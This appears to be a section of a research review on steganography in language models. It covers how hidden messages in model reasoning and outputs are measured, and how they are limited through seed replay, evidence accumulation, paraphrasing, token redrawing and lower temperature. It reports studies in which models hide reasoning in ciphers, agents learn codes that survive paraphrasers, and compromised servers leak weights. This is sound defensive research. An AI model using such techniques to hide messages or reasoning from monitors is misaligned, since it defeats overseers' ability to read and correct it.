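In another test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it inserted a backdoor into a program. The task was to find the secret input that opened the backdoor. For every sentinel they tried, the gap grew as the model trained on more examples. The gap was smaller when the sentinel was a version of GPT-4.1 than when it was a version of GPT-5, possibly because related models can partly read each other's codes.

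The result also depends on the task. With one cipher that left numbers readable, the gap was near zero for predicting answers to maths problems. In the same texts, the gap for detecting remarks about being under evaluation rose sharply as the cipher covered more words. In the coin-flip test, giving the sentinel more time to think reduced the gap, and the sentinel identified the codewords more often.

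A signal that everyone can read should produce no gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which determined the decision. The original model, acting as sentinel, and the trained model both predicted decisions from the summaries with about 88% accuracy. The original model gained more from the summaries than the trained model did, so the normalised gap was −1. The tone was a problem, but it wasn't steganography by this definition.

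#### What the gap needs

The codes in these experiments were either crude or openly readable. None of the experiments used a distribution-preserving scheme, so the ability to detect one has been inferred from the definition but not shown in practice.

Measuring the gap also requires access to the receiver. The monitor has this access when a model writes notes to itself, because it can run the same model on them, but not when the receiver is an outsider with a secret key, as in the attacks that Westphal and colleagues study. The monitor must also choose a task to which the hidden information is relevant, and the receiver has to act on that information during the test. A message about what to do next month would produce no gap today, and neither would one that the receiver pretends not to understand. A positive gap can also arise without hidden content, because a less capable sentinel may fail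 to follow the text. Anwar and colleagues suggest testing several sentinels of different ability.

A receiver's failure to decode a message is weak evidence that none was hidden. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,200 responses in which three models tried to hide a word or phrase. In 168 cases, a program could reconstruct the message although the receiving model had failed to decode it. A receiver's success can also be misleading. When the researchers altered one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash still returned the original message for 44 of them, so it evidently wasn't just decoding the text.

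A monitor that knows the instructions and checks only for the expected pattern can also miss hidden messages. In 706 responses, Tailor and colleagues could reconstruct the message from patterns that the instructions had never specified. All but 31 of these responses came from Gemini.

Anthropic has published a related test of its own models, and Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no other frontier lab had reported one. Anthropic has a second model paraphrase a trained model's reasoning, then fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy learns more, the original reasoning may contain hidden content, or the paraphrasing may have removed ordinary reasoning steps. Finding no difference is only weak evidence against hidden content, because some codes survive paraphrasing and the base model may fail to learn others.

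### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested a monitor that watches only high-entropy tokens. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detectors of hidden messages in text and listed five that can use large language models. They don't describe any of the five as selecting tokens by entropy, and they call this line of work underexplored.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to run, because Fleshman's detector already calculates the probability and entropy of every token in comments with and without hidden messages. Someone could train the same detector separately on all the tokens, on the fifth with the highest entropy, on the other four-fifths, and on a random fifth. Any detector with fewer tokens has less evidence, so the high-entropy fifth has to be compared with the random fifth to tell whether entropy is a good way to choose tokens.

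Each detector should have the same false-positive rate, say 1%, so that their miss rates are comparable. With 2,000 ordinary texts, that means about 20 false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The ordinary texts should come from several kinds of hardware and sampling software and include some from harmlessly fine-tuned models. Otherwise the detector may learn to flag any change.

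The texts with hidden messages should include outputs from a crude method, a model trained to encode information, and a distribution-preserving scheme. The distribution-preserving scheme is a control, so if any detector beats chance on it, the experiment has a flaw. For the trained model's texts, the researchers should calculate entropy twice, once using the trained model with its full prompt and once using the original model without the secret.

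If checking only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy catches as many texts as checking all of them, an entropy threshold would be a reasonable way to decide what a resource-intensive monitor should read. This result is more plausible for models trained to use free choices, but only if the monitor calculates entropy without the secret. With crude methods that override confident choices, checking the other four-fifths is more likely to catch texts that the top fifth misses, in which case a threshold would miss that evidence.

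## How can the capacity for hidden content be reduced?

A developer who can't detect a hidden message can still limit its size. A message can be hidden only where the model has a free choice of tokens, so the developer can remove those choices while the model writes or redo them afterwards.

### Replaying a response with its seed

Rinberg and colleagues designed a defence against a compromised server that leaks a company's model weights through ordinary-looking responses. The company logs every prompt, response and seed, and a separate trusted server rechecks a random sample of them. The seed fixes the random numbers used to choose tokens, so in principle an honest server has exactly one correct token at each position. Text with hundreds of bits of entropy for an ordinary reader therefore has almost none for the trusted server, which has the seed.

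The trusted server runs the model once over the finished text to get the next-token distribution at every position, then applies the sampler at each one. It doesn't generate the response again, because a single mismatch would make the two texts diverge. Checking the finished text is also faster, because a model typically processes existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as it writes new text. If 1% of messages hide data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, provided the compromised server can't predict which messages the trusted server will check.

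The numerical noise described earlier leaves a little freedom in the choice of tokens, even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, which can vary with the number of requests the server is handling. The rounding difference can decide a near-tie between two tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times to measure how often responses with the same beginning then diverged. About 95% of the points they compared had only one continuation. The figure was 99.8% for Llama-3.1-8B running on their own system.

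### Scoring a token and bounding the leak

The verifier can't reject every mismatch, so it estimates how likely the seed is to produce the observed token, allowing for noise. For the inverse-transform sampler, it centres a narrow bell curve on the random number u and measures how much of the curve falls within the token's share of the range from 0 to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, u is 0.965, and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01. The first token scores about 0.69 and the second about 0.31, so either could come from an honest server. If u is 0.5, the second token scores practically zero. For the Gumbel-max sampler, the verifier regenerates the noise values and estimates the chance that small errors would have made the observed token rank first.

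Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that score above a threshold at position t. A server that sends only accepted tokens can leak at most

Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

A position can carry at most one bit of hidden content if two tokens are accepted there, and none if only one is. If 2% of positions have two accepted tokens and the rest have one, a 500-token response can leak at most 10 bits.

The scores aren't perfectly calibrated. About 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore label a low-scoring token "suspicious" if it is among the model's few likeliest tokens and "dangerous" otherwise. If the cut-off is the eight likeliest tokens, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

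The method was tested on 500 real chatbot prompts, with responses of up to 500 tokens at temperature 1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound was below 0.5% of the maximum, which the paper describes as a slowdown of more than 200 times for an attacker. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The 0.5% bound is relative to a server that can send any token in the vocabulary, or about 17 bits per token. Text that used this full capacity would be gibberish, and a simple perplexity filter would catch it. An attacker who preserved the model's distribution could send only as many bits as the text has entropy, which Pang and Bai measured at 0.62 to 1.56 bits per token in three other models. The bound is about 0.086 bits per token, so the reduction against such an attacker is only about 7- to 18-fold. The true leak may be smaller still,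 because the bound assumes that the attacker can use every accepted token freely.

The false-positive rate is unclear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The plots show the rate in per cent, so 0.01% is more likely the intended figure. The rate is the fraction of honest tokens labelled dangerous, not of whole responses. Assuming these errors are independent, an honest 500-token response has about a 5% chance of containing at least one false positive if the rate is 0.01%, and about a 99% chance if it is 1%.

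Rinberg and colleagues also prove limits on hidden content for a receiver who doesn't know the seed. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, one theorem gives a limit slightly above 0.02 bits per token. Another, which they present as stronger, gives a looser limit of 0.86 bits with the same numbers, so its printed formula is probably wrong.

In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that replay protects less when outputs have higher entropy, and recommended thresholds that vary with the entropy at each position. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having the server settle near-ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, to remove some of the remaining freedom.

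### Combining evidence across responses

A patient attacker could alter so few tokens that no single response looks unusual. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test that accumulates evidence over many responses. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long it runs.

Between 41% and 87% of honest responses from the four models tested contained at least one mismatch, so counting responses with mismatches wouldn't work well. The gap between the top two tokens under the seed is more informative. Honest mismatches occurred at roughly 10% to 40% of positions where the gap was narrowest, and at fewer than 0.1% where it was widest. The test therefore records whether each response has a mismatch at a gap wider than b, for seven values of b.

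For each value, the researchers use honest responses to find a cautious upper limit q on how often this event normally occurs. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response the software multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The software chooses λ, which controls how strongly the evidence reacts, from earlier responses only. Suppose q is 0.05 and λ is 4. An event then multiplies the evidence by 4.8, and a response without one multiplies it by 0.8. If events occur 5% of the time, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so honest traffic gives the evidence no tendency to grow. If they occur 20% of the time, the average factor is 1.6. The alarm sounds when the average of the seven running totals reaches 200.

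When the attacker didn't know the seed, the test caught every simulated attack on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knows the seed can make its changes look more like numerical noise, and detection then depended on the model. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught every attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token. That model produces more mismatches at wide gaps even without an attack, which makes attacks harder to detect.

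At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens. But 250 responses of Qwen3-30B-A3B's typical length would carry about 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit encryption keys. The test is therefore much better suited to protecting model weights than small secrets.

The experiment produced no false alarms, but the 1,000 simulated streams for each setting reused a limited set of responses, so they aren't 1,000 independent trials. The guarantee requires the prompts, model and serving software to stay the same as during calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their test with an alarm that goes off at the first token labelled dangerous. That alarm went off on nearly all honest streams, but Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their labels that way.

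### What replay can't catch

Replay detects differences between what a server sent and what the model would have written, so it can't detect signals the model itself produces. Rinberg and colleagues note that it offers no defence when a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Similarly, if a model has learned to leak a secret from its prompt, the trusted server, running the same model with the same prompt and seed, will reproduce the leak and approve it. Replay would also miss the number lists that transmit a preference for owls, and any reasoning a model hides in its choice of packings.

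The seeds must also come from outside the server's control. Otherwise, the server could try many seeds and send information by choosing one that produced a particular text, and every token would still pass the check.

### Rewriting the text

Having another model rewrite the output can disrupt hidden signals, whether they come from the original model or its server, because the second model chooses the words again. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured how much hidden information survives such rewriting.

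Researchers began by showing that a model can learn to use information hidden in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2,000 examples to agree with users' politics, which the model had to infer from a user's birth year and opinion of a past president. In the examples, the opening sentence of each answer encoded the election year the model needed to work out. Models trained this way matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% for models trained to answer directly. Random opening sentences didn't help, so the models were using the encoded year. In two of the six training runs, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately.

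One test of paraphrasing as a defence used programs that hid random bits in models' answers, because these programs were expected to hide more than the models of the time could hide unaided. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. One version of the paraphraser received only the answer. The other also received the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

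Paraphrasing almost always left less than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Llama-2-7B's answers to the same general instructions had about 615 bits of entropy per kilobyte, so the limit is about half a per cent of that entropy. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 10,000-token chain of thought, which is about 40 kilobytes, could still carry 120 bits. With GPT-4 as the judge, paraphrasing reduced performance by 8% on general instructions but very little on maths problems.

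The limit holds for the schemes tested but may not hold for others. The encoders in those schemes also couldn't adapt to weaknesses in the paraphraser, and later experiments show that such adaptation matters.

#### Signals in meaning

Anwar and colleagues trained a Qwen model to hide one bit in summaries of loan applications, using six signals. Two were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning, such as whether the summary presented the same facts favourably. They then tested a mild paraphraser and a more aggressive one told to disrupt hidden signals. The table shows how often the receiver still read the bit correctly. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

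| Where the signal was | No rewriting | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it also keeps any message encoded in the meaning. Even the 38% result doesn't show complete erasure, because a receiver who reversed every guess would be right 62% of the time.

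The aggressive paraphraser also lost or changed important content more often, in 16% of its rewrites compared with 3% of the mild ones, as judged by a model that compared them with the originals. In one case, a figure for annual expenses became a monthly figure. Anwar and colleagues planted all six signals, and they note that signals a model develops by itself might be easier to disrupt.

*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) likewise found that signals in a model's reasoning behaviour survive ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in its wording. However, paraphrasing that targets the specific behaviour removes much of this advantage.

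#### Agents that learn through the paraphraser

Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing on pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that had learned to pass one of four secrets through routine security updates. When a separate agent paraphrased the final updates, the receiver's accuracy in identifying the secret fell from 98.8% to 45%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, paraphrasing reduced the information each message carried about the secret from 1.9 bits to 0.14 bits.

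Three new pairs then worked with the paraphraser from their first exchange. After 60 rounds, their receivers were 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accurate, or 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message. The three matched pairs without rewriting all reached 100%. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often pairs develop a code that survives paraphrasing, but they show that testing a paraphraser only on an existing code can greatly overstate its protection. Some rewrites also changed facts, for example by describing available logs as under active review.

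The same problem arises if developers paraphrase a model's reasoning during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that if the reasoning drifts into a form the paraphraser can't follow, rewriting will damage it and the model will score worse, so training favours readable reasoning. But training also favours any code that gets through the paraphraser. The roadmap suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that such codes won't work with both.

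Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser, a small Qwen model, to make hidden content readable instead of erasing it. They rewarded the paraphraser for helping an outside reader understand coin-flip reasoning written in codewords, as long as the original model's answers stayed the same. The training nearly eliminated the steganographic gap.

### Rewriting only the uncertain tokens

These paraphrasers could change any part of a text. A lighter method would redraw only the uncertain tokens, using fresh random numbers that the sender can't predict.

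Suppose a message is hidden in a series of even choices between two interchangeable words, and the defender redraws a random share r of them. A redrawn word matches the original half the time, so each word ends up different with probability r/2. The remaining capacity of each choice is

1 − h(r/2), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Redrawing half the words leaves room for 0.19 hidden bits per choice, or 19 bits over 100 choices. Redrawing 90% leaves 0.007 bits per choice, or less than 1 bit over 100 choices, and redrawing all of them leaves none. An entropy threshold would also leave any bits hidden at near-certain tokens in place.

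Tokens that were equally likely when the model chose between them are often not interchangeable once the rest of the text exists. A model may be equally likely to write that a meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, but if the next sentence mentions "the following day, Wednesday", only Tuesday fits. A defender who redraws tokens but keeps the later text must therefore keep "Tuesday" and whatever bit it carries. Changing the day would require rewriting everything that depends on it and might make the date wrong. Redrawing therefore works well for synonyms but badly for forking tokens. It also leaves larger patterns intact, such as the order of the arguments or the number of steps.

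Roger and Greenblatt describe a similar limit on whole-text paraphrasing, which they call "high entropy major choices". If a model illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, a weaker paraphraser may suspect a hidden message but be unable to think of another example that works. In code, it may not know whether swapping two function calls is safe. They propose penalising the original model for such choices and expecting it, for instance, to use the standard example or a number from a common cryptographic library. This limits the model's choices before the text is paraphrased.

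If the model that redraws the tokens has learned a code, as in the packing task, it would mostly redraw the same ones. A model that hasn't learned the code avoids this problem, but may introduce mistakes if it is weaker. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, replacing about 8% of tokens with a stronger model's choices changed many final answers.

Anwar and colleagues describe "tandem training", which deliberately uses such replacements. A weaker model writes some of the tokens in a stronger model's reasoning, so the stronger model has to reason in a way that still works when those tokens are replaced. The stronger model's performance falls but stays above the weaker model's.

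### The conflict with watermarking

Redrawing tokens to erase hidden messages also erases watermarks, because both depend on choices between interchangeable tokens. The earlier watermarked text had 40 uncertain tokens and a z-score of 4.8. Redrawing a random half of those tokens without the key halves the expected excess of green tokens, which lowers the z-score to about 2.4. A detector would then need four times as much text to reach 4.8 again. If 90% of the tokens were redrawn, it would need a hundred times as much.

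The capacity for hidden messages falls at almost the same rate, to about a fifth and then to less than a hundredth, so no setting of r removes the messages while keeping the watermark. Roger and Greenblatt saw the same effect when they hid messages using watermarking methods. Paraphrasing erased nearly all of the information.

A developer who controls both the rewriting and the watermarking can avoid the conflict by adding the watermark last, through the random numbers that the rewriting model uses. An outside company that rewrites another developer's text can't restore the original watermark without the key. Rinberg and colleagues note that replay and watermarking can work together, as long as the trusted server also has any secret key the watermark uses.

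### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature reduces entropy at every token, but it has the least effect where the model is most uncertain. The table applies the temperature formula to the 500-token example, in which 400 tokens are near-certain and 100 each have three options with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The calculation does not include the effect of different choices on later tokens.

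| Temperature | Near-certain tokens | Uncertain tokens | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 150 bits | 158 bits |
| 0.5 | Less than 0.1 bits | 125 bits | 125 bits |
| 0.25 | Practically none | 61 bits | 61 bits |
| 0 | None | None | None |

Halving the temperature removes only a fifth of the capacity. Lowering it much further reduces variety, can make a model repeat itself, and leaves fewer token choices for embedding a watermark.

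These limits apply only to a sender that follows the model's distribution at the stated temperature. A compromised server can ignore the setting unless someone checks its output. A model can also send a message at temperature zero if the message is in its prompt, because a different message can then produce a different text. Most of the schemes in which Roger and Greenblatt prompted a model to hide information ran at temperature zero, and several carried multiple bits per answer before paraphrasing.
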